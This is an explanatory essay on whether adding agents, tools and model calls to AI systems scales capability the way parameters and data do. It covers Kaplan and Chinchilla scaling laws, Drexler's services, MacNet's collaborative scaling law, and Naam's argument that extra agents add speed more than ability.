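# How the capability of an AI system changes as modules, tools and agents are added

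## Scaling laws for models and what it means to scale a composed system

A composed AI system consists of several parts that exchange inputs and outputs. These may be repeated calls to one language model, agents that share a task, or a model and the search engine it queries. Such systems are attractive partly because developers can add a part without training a new model, but it is harder to say how much each added part contributes. For single models, researchers fit a formula to the performance of small, cheap models and use it to predict how well a large, expensive one will do. Some people expect a similar formula to relate a composed system's performance to its number of parts. Others expect extra parts to mainly make the system faster, or attribute most of the gain to the model itself and the computing power it uses.

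### Scaling laws for a single model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token in a test text, averaged over the text. A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because text is partly unpredictable.

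A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this loss from the amount of some input to training. The inputs are the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the compute C, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Compute is approximately 6ND, because each token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the network and four in the backward pass.

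Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. As long as the other inputs were plentiful, the loss followed a power law in each one:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

In the last formula, C is the compute, measured in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10^19 operations each). The formula applies when the developer divides that compute optimally between model size and training length.

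Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameter count N, for example, multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.949, a reduction of about 5%. A second doubling removes about 5% of what remains. Ten doublings, which make the model roughly a thousand times larger, cut the loss by 41%, and halving it takes a model some 9,000 times larger. These returns are modest, but the law became influential, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, because it holds over many orders of magnitude, so a developer can forecast the result of a very costly training run from cheap ones.

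Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a different formula to more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability of text, which sets a floor on the loss that no amount of training removes. The other two terms add loss because the model and its training data are finite. The exponents look much larger than Kaplan's, but they describe only the part of the loss above the floor, and Kaplan's formulas have no floor. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out the floor can easily shrink an estimated exponent by more than half. The constants were also slightly off because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*,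 Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data reconstructed from a published plot and obtained a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37.

The two teams disagreed about how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

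In 2026 researchers still regard scaling laws as a foundation of model development, though *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats any particular law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) shows that Hoffmann's formula misjudges the loss when model size and data are far out of proportion, because it adds the penalties for limited model size and limited data as if they were independent. Developers also train small models far beyond Hoffmann's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, since small models are cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) puts the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

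### Modules, model calls, agents and tools

A component is any countable part of a composed system, so "adding components" can mean quite different things. A module is a part of a single network that is trained together with the rest, such as an "expert" sub-network in a model that sends each token to only a few experts. A model call is one run of a model on one input. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) studies systems built only from calls, in which the same model answers a question many times and the system returns the most common answer.

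An agent is a language model run in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result each time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an agent by four elements: a reasoning policy (normally the language model), a set of available actions, a memory, and a function that maps the history of actions and observations to the next action. The actions in this definition are calls to tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a search engine, a calculator or a command line.

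The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and control flow. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness assembles the prompt, processes the model's answer, carries out any tool call and starts the next turn of the loop. When there are several agents, one often serves as the orchestrator, which splits the task, assigns the pieces and combines the results.

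The size of a composed system depends on what one counts. Kim and colleagues classify a system as single-agent whenever one model instance controls one sequential loop, even if it uses tools and criticises its own drafts. An agent that drafts, criticises and redrafts is therefore one agent but makes at least three model calls. Similarly, a programming assistant with 16 tools that calls its model 200 times while repairing a fault has a size of 1 if one counts agents, 16 if one counts tools and 200 if one counts model calls. A plot of success against "number of components" will look different in each case.

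### Why components are harder to count than parameters

Even for parameters, the choice of what to count was enough to change a recommendation about models costing millions of dollars. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) starts from Hoffmann's fitted law, removes the embeddings from the count, restricts the calculation to models as small as Kaplan's, and arrives close to Kaplan's advice on how to spend compute. Barkeshli and colleagues also reproduced the discrepancy between the two recommendations in their own experiments by including or excluding embeddings. Van Duijn and colleagues instead attribute it to training runs that had not yet converged.

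Parameters are a convenient input to a scaling law because they are nearly interchangeable. Kaplan and colleagues compared a network of 6 very wide layers with one of 48 narrower layers and found losses within 3% of each other. Shape hardly mattered once the total number of parameters was fixed, so a single number N can represent the whole network.

The components of a composed system vary widely. One tool may be a calculator and another a web search engine, and one agent may take three steps while another takes three hundred. Their arrangement also matters. Kim and colleagues kept prompts, tools and compute the same and varied how the agents were organised. Relative to a single agent, the results ranged from an 81% improvement on financial analysis, with an orchestrator, to a 70% loss on a planning task, with agents that worked separately. A formula based only on the number of agents could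 not predict both results.

Components also overlap. Ten copies of one model, given the same prompt, tend to make the same mistakes, and a second search engine adds little if it indexes the same pages as the first. The tenth component then adds much less than the first, even though each raises the component count by one.

Adding parameters increases compute at a known rate, since doubling N doubles C when the number of tokens is fixed. The compute that an extra agent adds depends on how long it works and how much the agents write to one another. Kim and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic, an AI developer, of 15 times more tokens for agents. If a team beats a single agent while using many times as many tokens, the gain may come from the team's structure or from the extra tokens alone. An equal-compute comparison separates these explanations by allowing both sides the same number of tokens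 or steps. It can put teams at a disadvantage, because each agent gets only a share of the total and uses part of that share for coordination.

Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, suggest separating several kinds of scaling in agent systems. A developer can add agents or roles, add rounds of interaction, enlarge resources such as memory, or raise capability through a better base model or more tools. One change can involve others. For example, a new agent may come with its own memory and tools, and if an experiment adds all of them at once, researchers cannot tell which one produced the gain.

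### The shapes a curve can take

Once we have chosen a component that we can count, success plotted against the number of components could take any of four shapes. It could follow a power law in which each doubling removes a fixed fraction of the remaining failures; the law has to describe failures because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. It could rise and then level off below 100%. It could peak and then decline, as Chen and colleagues observed for majority voting on several question sets. Or it could stay flat. The invented numbers below compare these shapes for a system that starts at 40%.

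| Shape | 1 component | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 40% | 62% | 76% | 85% |
| Levelling off | 40% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Peak, then decline | 40% | 61% | 52% | 38% |
| Flat | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

At ten components, three of the rows are within two percentage points of each other, which is much less than the noise in most benchmarks. An experiment that stops at ten agents can therefore show that agents help but cannot establish a scaling law. By contrast, Kaplan and colleagues report trends for model scaling over six orders of magnitude in parameters and eight in compute.

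To establish the shape of a scaling curve, one must compare how well different curves fit, as well as measure over a wide range. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted their loss curves with a power law and with an exponential, a curve that levels off quickly. For loss against data, the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller. The literature on teams of agents has no result as decisive. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that found logistic growth (an S-shaped curve that levels off) and other work that found no universal pattern.

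The scaling curves for models now also have some theory behind them. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text: how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows. Because these are properties of language, they give no reason to expect a power law in the number of agents or tools.

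### Accuracy, coverage and speed

The measure on the vertical axis of a scaling plot needs to be chosen as carefully as the one on the horizontal axis. Accuracy is the share of problems for which the system's final answer is correct. Coverage is the share for which at least one of many attempts is correct, whether or not the system can tell which one. The two can differ widely. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt and makes 20 independent attempts, coverage is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If the system can't check the answers and picks one at random, its accuracy is still 10%. If it has a reliable check that takes little compute, such as a proof checker, it can find the correct attempt, and accuracy approaches coverage.

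Speed is the time the system takes to finish. Ten agents that each read a tenth of an archive may finish in about a tenth of the time and return exactly what one agent working alone would have returned. Users may value that speed highly, but it does not mean the system can solve a problem it could not solve before. A report that a larger team "performs better" is therefore of little use unless readers know which of the three quantities improved.

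### Why the comparison needs a shared unit

It is also hard to tell whether adding components brings returns comparable to adding parameters and data, because studies of the two measure different things. Model scaling laws predict loss, an average over all the tokens in a text, while studies of composed systems report success on tasks. A 5% fall in loss does not correspond to any fixed rise in task success.

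A simplified case shows why. Suppose a task is solved only if the model produces all k tokens of the right answer. If the loss on those tokens averages L, the chance of success is e^(−kL). Cutting L by 5% then raises a success rate of 50% to 52%, and a success rate of 1% to 1.3%. Cutting it by 41%, the result of the ten doublings above, raises 50% to 66%, 10% to 26% and 1% to 7%. The same improvement in loss can look large or small depending on the initial success rate. This effect can also make steady progress look sudden. Van Duijn and colleagues describe work in which apparent jumps in ability disappeared once the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a smoother measure.

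Performance on real tasks is even less regular, because the loss on one task's answers need not fall at the average rate. On web text from a standard collection, Chinchilla's error per byte was only 3.5% below Gopher's, but on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. Sometimes performance falls as training compute grows. In one test that van Duijn and colleagues describe, the model sees examples in which every good bet happened to win, then must judge whether a bet was worth taking, and models trained with more compute fell below chance.

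A shared unit has to relate task success to compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) expresses the step from Kaplan's budget split to Hoffmann's as a compute multiplier, which is the compute of a Kaplan-style run divided by the compute a Hoffmann-style run needs to reach the same loss. The same ratio works for task success. If a team of agents reaches 60% on a benchmark with 5 units of compute and a single agent needs 8, the team has a multiplier of 1.6. If the single agent needs only 3, the multiplier is 0.6 and the team wastes compute.

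Comparing parameters and components in this unit is complicated because they use compute at different times. A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token to run, so ten calls to a 70-billion-parameter model use roughly as much compute as one equally long call to a 700-billion-parameter model. But the larger model has to be trained first, which is worthwhile only if enough queries share the training compute. The trade-off between adding components and adding parameters therefore depends on how often the system will run. Speed needs a separate measurement, since ten calls use the same compute whether they run in parallel or in sequence. With these provisos, an experiment could refute the claim about comparable returns, which implies that doubling a system's total compute by adding components should raise its success on a given task about as much as doubling it by enlarging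 the model or training it further.

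## The case that more components make a more capable system

The broadest form of this view predates today's language-model agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that general intelligence could be a growing collection of services, with no all-purpose machine at its centre. A service is a task done for a person or another program. The forum LessWrong defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. This definition includes translating a document but not pursuing an open-ended goal indefinitely.

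### General ability as a collection of services

In a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler uses human organisations as his model. Hardly anyone knows enough organic chemistry, mechanical engineering and finance to build and run a chemical plant alone, but a company of specialists can do it. Because these subjects have little to do with one another, the specialists can learn them separately and do most of their daily work in parallel. Drexler expects AI systems to follow this pattern, with broad services that call on narrower ones in an architecture "neither atomized nor monolithic".

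Drexler explains how narrow services could add up to a general system by picturing all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of that space, like a tile on a floor. Broader services are larger tiles, and the gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can yet do. To find the right service for a task, the system could represent the task and the services as vectors (lists of numbers) and look up the services whose vectors are closest to the task's. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, so searching a very large collection need not be slow.

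For tasks that no existing service covers, Drexler relies on services that develop new ones. One might train a model on demand. Another, which is slower and uses more resources, might search through network designs, training methods and datasets. Much of the argument depends on these services, because Drexler equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new capabilities. He argues that a broad, integrated collection of services that can extend itself this way "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence".

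His claim about the number of services is more modest than this conclusion may suggest. He writes that "the size of individual tiles does not determine the breadth of their aggregate scope", meaning that many narrow services can cover as wide a range of tasks as a few broad ones. In his chapters on how services combine, he gives no formula for ability as a function of the number of services, and he doesn't say that ability rises in proportion to it.

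Adding services can widen the range of tasks a system handles without making it better at any one of them. Suppose users bring 100 equally common kinds of task, and each service handles a different kind with 80% success. Ten services then solve 8% of all requests and fifty solve 40%, but success on each kind covered is still 80%. The score on a benchmark that mixes all the kinds equally would rise in a straight line until there were 100 services, while the score on a translation benchmark would jump when the translation service was added and then stay flat.

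Since 2019, the breadth of an AI system has also come to depend less on how many services it contains. Drexler found it "difficult to imagine" what generalisation by a single system could mean across the full range of human knowledge. Today one language model translates, writes programs, summarises contracts and describes images, work that he expected to divide among many services. A system can therefore become broader while its number of components falls, though this doesn't refute Drexler, since a general model can itself be a service and can call on others.

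Drexler describes how more services could lead to better ones. If AI can automate any human task, it can automate the tasks of AI research, and each automated step then speeds up the development of the next. An added component could therefore make the whole system more capable. But it would do so largely by producing better models, so it would be hard to say how much of the gain came from the number of components.

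### Counting chains of tools

Drexler counts tiles, but a system can also use its components in sequence, and the number of possible sequences grows much faster than the number of components. If order matters and tools can be reused, n tools allow n^k chains of k steps. Twenty tools allow 20^3 = 8,000 three-step chains and forty allow 40^3 = 64,000, so doubling the toolkit multiplies the number of chains by eight. For ten-step chains, the same doubling multiplies the number by 1,024.

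Counting the possible chains of components gives the most optimistic estimate of how ability grows as components are added, but most chains are useless. A currency converter followed by a spell checker and then a weather service, for example, solves nobody's problem. The useful measure is the number of tasks that become solvable, and the number of chains is a poor guide to it. Adding a tool that runs program code creates as many new chains as adding a second calculator, but the code tool may make thousands of tasks solvable, while the second calculator adds none.

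The count also leaves out the work of finding the right chain. If exactly one chain solves a task and the system tries chains at random, it needs about 4,000 attempts on average with 20 tools and about 32,000 with 40. For a task that the first 20 tools could already solve, the extra 20 only make the search longer. A system that can judge which tool comes next has much less extra work. Doubling the toolkit doubles its options at each step, which adds one yes-or-no decision per step, or three for a three-step chain. So the combinatorial argument is strongest for a system that already plans well, and planning is mostly an ability of the model. Drexler's fast lookup offers limited help because it finds services that resemble a task, and the right first step may not resemble the task.

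The system then has to carry out the chain, and longer chains fail more often. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and one failure spoils the result, a three-step chain works 86% of the time and a ten-step chain 60%. The number of possible chains grows fastest among the long ones, which are the least reliable.

### Training agents to work together

Agents can do some of this planning and checking themselves, and in 2026 the argument for more components has mostly become an argument for more agents. In October 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI based this argument on compute. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, reasons for thousands of tokens before it answers, and researchers found that this extra computation made the model far more capable. A swarm, meaning dozens to thousands of agents on one task, is another way to turn compute into performance. It may also get around the limits of the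 context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, because each agent has its own.

Noam Brown, who leads work on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, described the larger ambition in a June 2025 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He said that prehistoric people were anatomically the same as people today, and that humans can now build semiconductors and nuclear reactors because billions of them have cooperated and competed over thousands of years. He called current AIs "the cavemen of AI" and said that if billions of them could cooperate and compete over a long period, they might produce things far beyond what any of them can produce now.

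The analogy supports more than one conclusion, because a civilisation both has many members and keeps what they learn. A thousand agents whose notes are lost at the end of a run have only the first advantage. The interviewer asked Brown whether he meant a stored library of skills or retraining models on what the agents had discovered, but Brown declined to say. The answer matters here because, if the gains come from retraining, the agents are a source of training data and the improvement is in the model.

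Brown told Latent Space that earlier teams of agents had disappointed because much of the field had been "very heuristic" and had not followed the "bitter lesson". That phrase comes from an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods that use more compute eventually beat methods built on human insight into a particular problem. On this account, a developer who writes a fixed script for a manager agent to hand work to a coder agent and then to a tester agent has built in a guess about how to organise the work, and the script does not improve as compute grows. Understanding AI cites as an example a slide from OpenAI's own 2025 developer conference, which was full of strict architecture and formal hierarchy.

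Brown gave a second reason in September 2026, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Developers had trained earlier reasoning models to work alone, and these models' reasoning was disrupted by messages from other agents. OpenAI now trains some of its models in environments that contain other agents, gives them messaging tools, and encourages them to reach objectives together. The agents then arrange themselves differently for different tasks, which Brown called "a very difficult thing to train".

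If Brown is right, older experiments underestimate what a team of agents can do because they tested models that had not been trained to work together. But there is little public evidence for this. Understanding AI notes that Brown attributed the recent success mainly to models becoming more general and powerful, and that he did not describe the training in enough detail for anyone to separate its effect from that of a better model. He also gave multi-agent work less than a tenth of the credit for OpenAI's best-known swarm result, in which 10,000 agents worked on a famous mathematics problem.

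Researchers from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley provide more direct support in a September 2026 paper described by the newsletter Understanding AI. They compared teams of agents with single agents that had plenty of time and resources. The teams scored higher on certain benchmarks, and on one task only the team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. The newsletter leaves open whether these results hold beyond a few examples. If they do, finishing sooner is not a team's only advantage.

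Another argument is that faster work eventually leads to more capable systems. A swarm that runs AI experiments in parallel does not become more capable itself, but it may help produce a more capable model sooner. This is similar to Drexler's service that develops new services. Brown does not expect AI research to speed up a hundredfold any time soon, though he did not rule out a threefold increase.

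### The collaborative scaling law

None of these arguments predicts how much the next agent will add. The best-known attempt to measure this is *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian et al., 2024), which reported a "collaborative scaling law". In its system, MacNet, agents revise one another's work, whereas *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024) puts repeated answers to a vote.

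MacNet arranges its agents in a directed acyclic graph, a network of nodes joined by one-way connections that never loop back. Each node holds an "actor", which produces a piece of work such as an answer, a program or a paragraph. Each connection holds a "critic", which comments on the previous actor's work and then instructs the next actor to revise it. Each interaction has at most three rounds of exchange. An actor starts only when everything upstream of it has finished, and it merges the versions it receives if there are several. Agents pass on only the finished work, without the discussion that led to it, so in the most densely connected network the text that the last agent must read grows in proportion to the number of nodes instead of its square.

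The networks ranged from 1 to 64 nodes. The paper's figure of "over a thousand agents" includes the critics, one for each connection between nodes. A fully connected network of 64 nodes has 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 connections, which makes 2,080 agents in total. A simple chain of 64 nodes has 63 connections, which makes 127 agents.

Qian and colleagues used GPT-3.5, but say that open-source models showed a similar pattern. They tested it on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam), HumanEval (short programming problems), SRDD (whole software projects) and CommonGen-Hard (writing coherent sentences from given concepts). Networks of about four nodes received the following scores out of 100.

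| System | MMLU | HumanEval | SRDD | CommonGen-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, step-by-step reasoning | 35.4 | 61.0 | 72.2 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| Chain | 66.3 | 37.2 | 80.6 | 59.0 | 60.8 |
| Star | 44.6 | 55.5 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 62.7 |
| Tree | 34.2 | 48.8 | 80.4 | 77.2 | 60.2 |
| Fully connected | 68.3 | 51.2 | 77.9 | 55.3 | 63.2 |
| Layered | 27.8 | 49.4 | 76.2 | 71.8 | 56.3 |
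| Random connections | 68.8 | 52.4 | 80.5 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

Five of the six layouts scored higher than the single agent on average, but all six scored lower on HumanEval. The largest gain was on MMLU, from 35% to 69%. The starting score was low, since guessing on a four-option exam yields 25% and Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU using a single model. The prompts differed, so Chinchilla's score isn't strictly comparable, but I think the gain is partly recovery from a poor single-agent setup.

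To find the effect of size, Qian and colleagues raised the number of nodes n and watched the average score. It grew slowly, then quickly, and then flattened, a pattern they describe with a logistic curve:

f(n) = γ / (1 + e^(−β(log n − α))) + δ

Here δ is the floor, γ the total rise, α the logarithm of the number of nodes at which half the rise has happened, and β the steepness. Each layout has its own four constants. In a hypothetical layout with a floor of 50%, a total rise of 20 points, a midpoint at 8 nodes and a steepness of 2, going from 8 to 16 nodes adds 6 points, and going from 64 to 128 adds 0.2. The score stays below 70% no matter how many nodes are added.

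Hoffmann's formula for models also approaches a floor, so levelling off does not in itself count against the law. But MacNet levels off much sooner. Kaplan and colleagues saw steady improvement over six orders of magnitude in parameters, while MacNet went from its slow start to its plateau within a factor of 64 in nodes. Most layouts saturated at about a hundred agents, and the MacNet paper suggests 16 nodes as a reasonable choice. The fit is also weak evidence for this particular shape, because doubling from 1 to 64 gives only seven sizes, and a curve with four adjustable constants can pass close to seven points without being the true one.

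The paper attributes the rise to larger networks catching rarer faults. If a fault has probability p of coming up in one exchange, the chance that it comes up at least once in m exchanges is 1 − (1 − p)^m, and in a dense network m grows with the square of the number of nodes. With one exchange per connection, a fault with a 1% chance comes up 6% of the time in a fully connected network of 4 nodes and 70% of the time in one of 16. In the software task, the critics raised about a dozen kinds of issue in small networks and several dozen in large ones, and the actors adopted 93% of the suggestions. The same formula explains the ceiling, because a fault that the model can't recognise has p = 0 and never comes up, however large the network. Once the critics have raised every fault that the model can recognise, adding more critics finds nothing new.

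Extra calls alone do not seem to explain the gain. When Qian and colleagues gave the competing methods an equal number of model calls, majority voting improved results by only 0.9% and stopped improving at about eight agents. However, an equal number of calls does not guarantee an equal number of tokens, and the output became 7.5 times longer between 1 and 16 nodes. They acknowledge that longer outputs score higher on length-sensitive measures, so some of the rise on the open-ended tasks may reflect length more than quality.

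### Whether the law holds elsewhere

Later work has not established the logistic curve as a general law. Kim and colleagues cite research that found no universal pattern, and *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a proposal for building systems out of many small language models, calls the quantitative study of scale "mixed". It compares MacNet's result with work in which returns to additional calls rise and then fall, and with debates between agents, which help in some settings but do not beat a well-tuned single model in others.

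The sharpest contrast is *AgentsNet* (2025), which tests whether agents can coordinate when each can write only to its neighbours in a network. The tasks include electing a single leader and agreeing on one value. In the experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and cheap Google model, was run on 81 networks, with enough rounds for messages to cross each network and return. Success fell smoothly as the networks grew from 20 agents, and was close to zero on every task at 100.

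This result is less damaging to MacNet's law than it looks. In MacNet the task stays the same as agents are added, whereas in *AgentsNet* the task is coordination itself, so each new agent also adds work. Electing a leader among 100 agents, for example, is harder than among 20. The result does rule out the simplest form of the view, that more agents help with any task.

Brown could answer that GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both came out before OpenAI described training models to cooperate, so neither experiment tests the kind of team he has in mind. That objection is fair, but it would be stronger with a curve showing how performance changes with the number of agents. He said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000 on OpenAI's mathematics problem, but the company had not checked because running thousands of agents is so expensive.

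## The case that more parallel agents add speed but little ability

On OpenAI's mathematics problem, 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam suspects that extra agents usually add little. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he argues that more agents let a system solve many problems sooner but do much less to help it solve harder ones. He calls the first benefit speed and the second intelligence.

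### Naam's argument

Naam is answering people who expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. Part of the case for runaway improvement is that developers could have enormous numbers of AI researchers working at once. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and other writers speak of millions of engineers working on AI research. Naam points out that Amodei assumes the intelligence from the start, because each of his geniuses is already more capable than a Nobel Prize winner. Naam asks what having so many researchers would add if they were copies of today's models.

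Naam ranks the possible relationships between input and output by how much extra input each further gain requires. Independent jobs, such as translating separate documents, can have linear returns, so twice the agents produce twice the output. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input. With an exponent of 0.2 it takes 32 times the input, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in input adds a fixed amount, say five points on a test. On the weakest curves, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and some of these curves reach a ceiling. Naam reads the clearest evidence on larger teams as showing logarithmic returns or worse.

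In a simple model, adding agents can make a team much faster but only slightly more able. Suppose a benchmark has several equally large groups of problems. One attempt by one agent solves a problem in the first group with probability 1 in 10, in the second with probability 1 in 100, in the third 1 in 1,000, and so on. The agents work independently, and a reliable check picks out correct answers. A problem from the second group then takes one agent about 100 attempts on average, while ten agents need about ten rounds, so speed rises almost in proportion to the number of agents. But if each agent gets only one attempt per problem, the team needs ten times as many agents to become likely to solve problems from roughly one more group. The number of problems solved therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, and it stops growing when the agents have no chance of solving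 the problems that remain.

In this model, a single agent with enough time would solve everything the team solves. The team seems more able only because it works faster and solves more before the deadline. Real teams could do better than the model predicts by dividing a task or correcting one another, or worse by repeating the same mistakes or spending their time on coordination.

Naam accepts that parallel agents can help search through many possible settings for an AI system. He considers them much less useful for conceptual breakthroughs, which he expects AI will need for self-sustaining self-improvement. He finds it hard to see even billions of copies of today's models making such breakthroughs repeatedly without better ways to divide problems among them. He also says that he would like more experimental data and that the returns from adding agents may change.

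### From a hundred agents to a billion

The essay's main comparison is in two charts. The first compares experimental results with the assumptions in forecasts of AI research, for up to 100 agents. The second extends the curves to a billion agents and scales each one so that its gain from one agent to ten equals one unit, which means only their shapes differ.

The table below uses this unit for six simple formulas. The numbers come from the formulas themselves, not from Naam's data.

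| Returns to more agents | Gain at 10 agents | At 100 | At a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output rises 2.6-fold per doubling | 1 | 25 | 110 billion |
| Linear | 1 | 11 | 110 million |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 1 | 4.2 | 15,000 |
| Power law, exponent 0.1 | 1 | 2.3 | 27 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Each tenfold increase adds half as much as the last | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

With a hundred agents, the gains under linear and logarithmic returns differ by a factor of five, which is enough to tell them apart. If a team's results follow the logarithmic row up to that point, they show without extrapolation that the optimistic assumption is wrong for that team and task.

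The billion-agent chart is much less trustworthy because its results depend mostly on which formula one chooses. The formulas in the three lowest rows give similar results at 100 agents (2.3, 2 and 1.5), but at a billion agents, ten million times as many, they give 27, 9 and 2.

Test scores also have a maximum, so any experimental curve that records them must eventually fall below the linear assumption, however well the agents work together. If ten agents score 10 points more than one agent on a test marked out of 100, linear returns would require a hundred agents to score 110 points more, which is impossible. Research output has no such maximum, so a fairer comparison would use an open-ended measure for both the experiments and the assumption, such as how much compute a new training method saves.

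Extrapolating from a smooth curve can also miss the point where adding agents stops helping. NTT Research and Harvard University's Center for Brain Science ran a game in which each agent sees only part of a national flag, and at least 85% of the group must agree on the country for three rounds in a row. According to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article in Croatian, groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses. An extrapolation from 4, 8 and 16 agents would have predicted further improvement.

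The peak at 16 is specific to this game, though. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports that putting GPT-5.4 in charge of the decision significantly improved outcomes in groups with a manager. Who made the decision mattered as much as how many agents took part. A curve from one arrangement of agents may therefore be a poor guide to a billion agents, whether it is pessimistic or optimistic.

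### How forecasts count parallel researchers

Forecasters usually adapt a formula from the economics of growth:

g = c × L^λ / A^β

Here g is the growth rate of software efficiency, which is how much an AI system can do with a given amount of compute. L is the amount of research labour, A is the level of efficiency already reached, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how progress changes as more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make ten times as much progress, perhaps because many of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become to find as the technology advances.

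There is evidence for β from outside AI. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites work by Bloom and colleagues, who found research effort rising and research productivity falling across a range of industries, products and firms. For AI itself, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find, as Noah Smith recounts in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

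Less evidence supports the values for λ. In a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use an illustrative model in which doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers, so λ is 1. Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling effective research labour raises the rate of software improvement about 2.6 times at a fixed software level. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, and a hundred times the labour would then produce about 570 times the progress. Naam treats both values as assumptions about researchers and compares them with measurements of agent teams.

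The comparison may be too harsh on the forecasts. Eth and Davidson's linear assumption covers only the number of papers, and their model separately makes each software improvement harder to find. A benchmark curve combines both effects, because additional agents make more attempts but the remaining problems are harder. Using the flat benchmark curve to set λ while keeping β in the formula would therefore count some of the difficulty twice. A more skilled researcher can also count as several ordinary ones in "effective" labour, so it is not necessarily a head count.

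Even so, the forecast depends heavily on λ. Suppose the hardware is fixed, so doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, and suppose each doubling requires 50% more research than the last. With λ at 1, research output doubles and the next doubling takes only 75% as long. With λ at 0.5, output rises by 41% and the next doubling takes 6% longer. Progress accelerates only if λ is above about 0.58. With logarithmic returns, going from 1,024 researchers to 2,048 raises output by just 10%, so the next doubling takes 36% longer, and the delays keep growing. This is why Naam considers logarithmic returns too weak for a runaway process.

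One set of figures from OpenAI suggests a low value of λ. Naam reports that token use per researcher at the company grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If tokens measured labour and experiments measured progress, λ would be about 0.1. Both measures are unreliable, because staff may have used many of the tokens for other work, a shortage of chips may have limited the number of experiments, and the experiments may have become more ambitious. Still, the figures show that a huge increase in AI activity can accompany a small increase in one measure of research.

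In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, his first essay on the subject, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That figure covers the whole loop, so it doesn't depend only on how well agents work in parallel.

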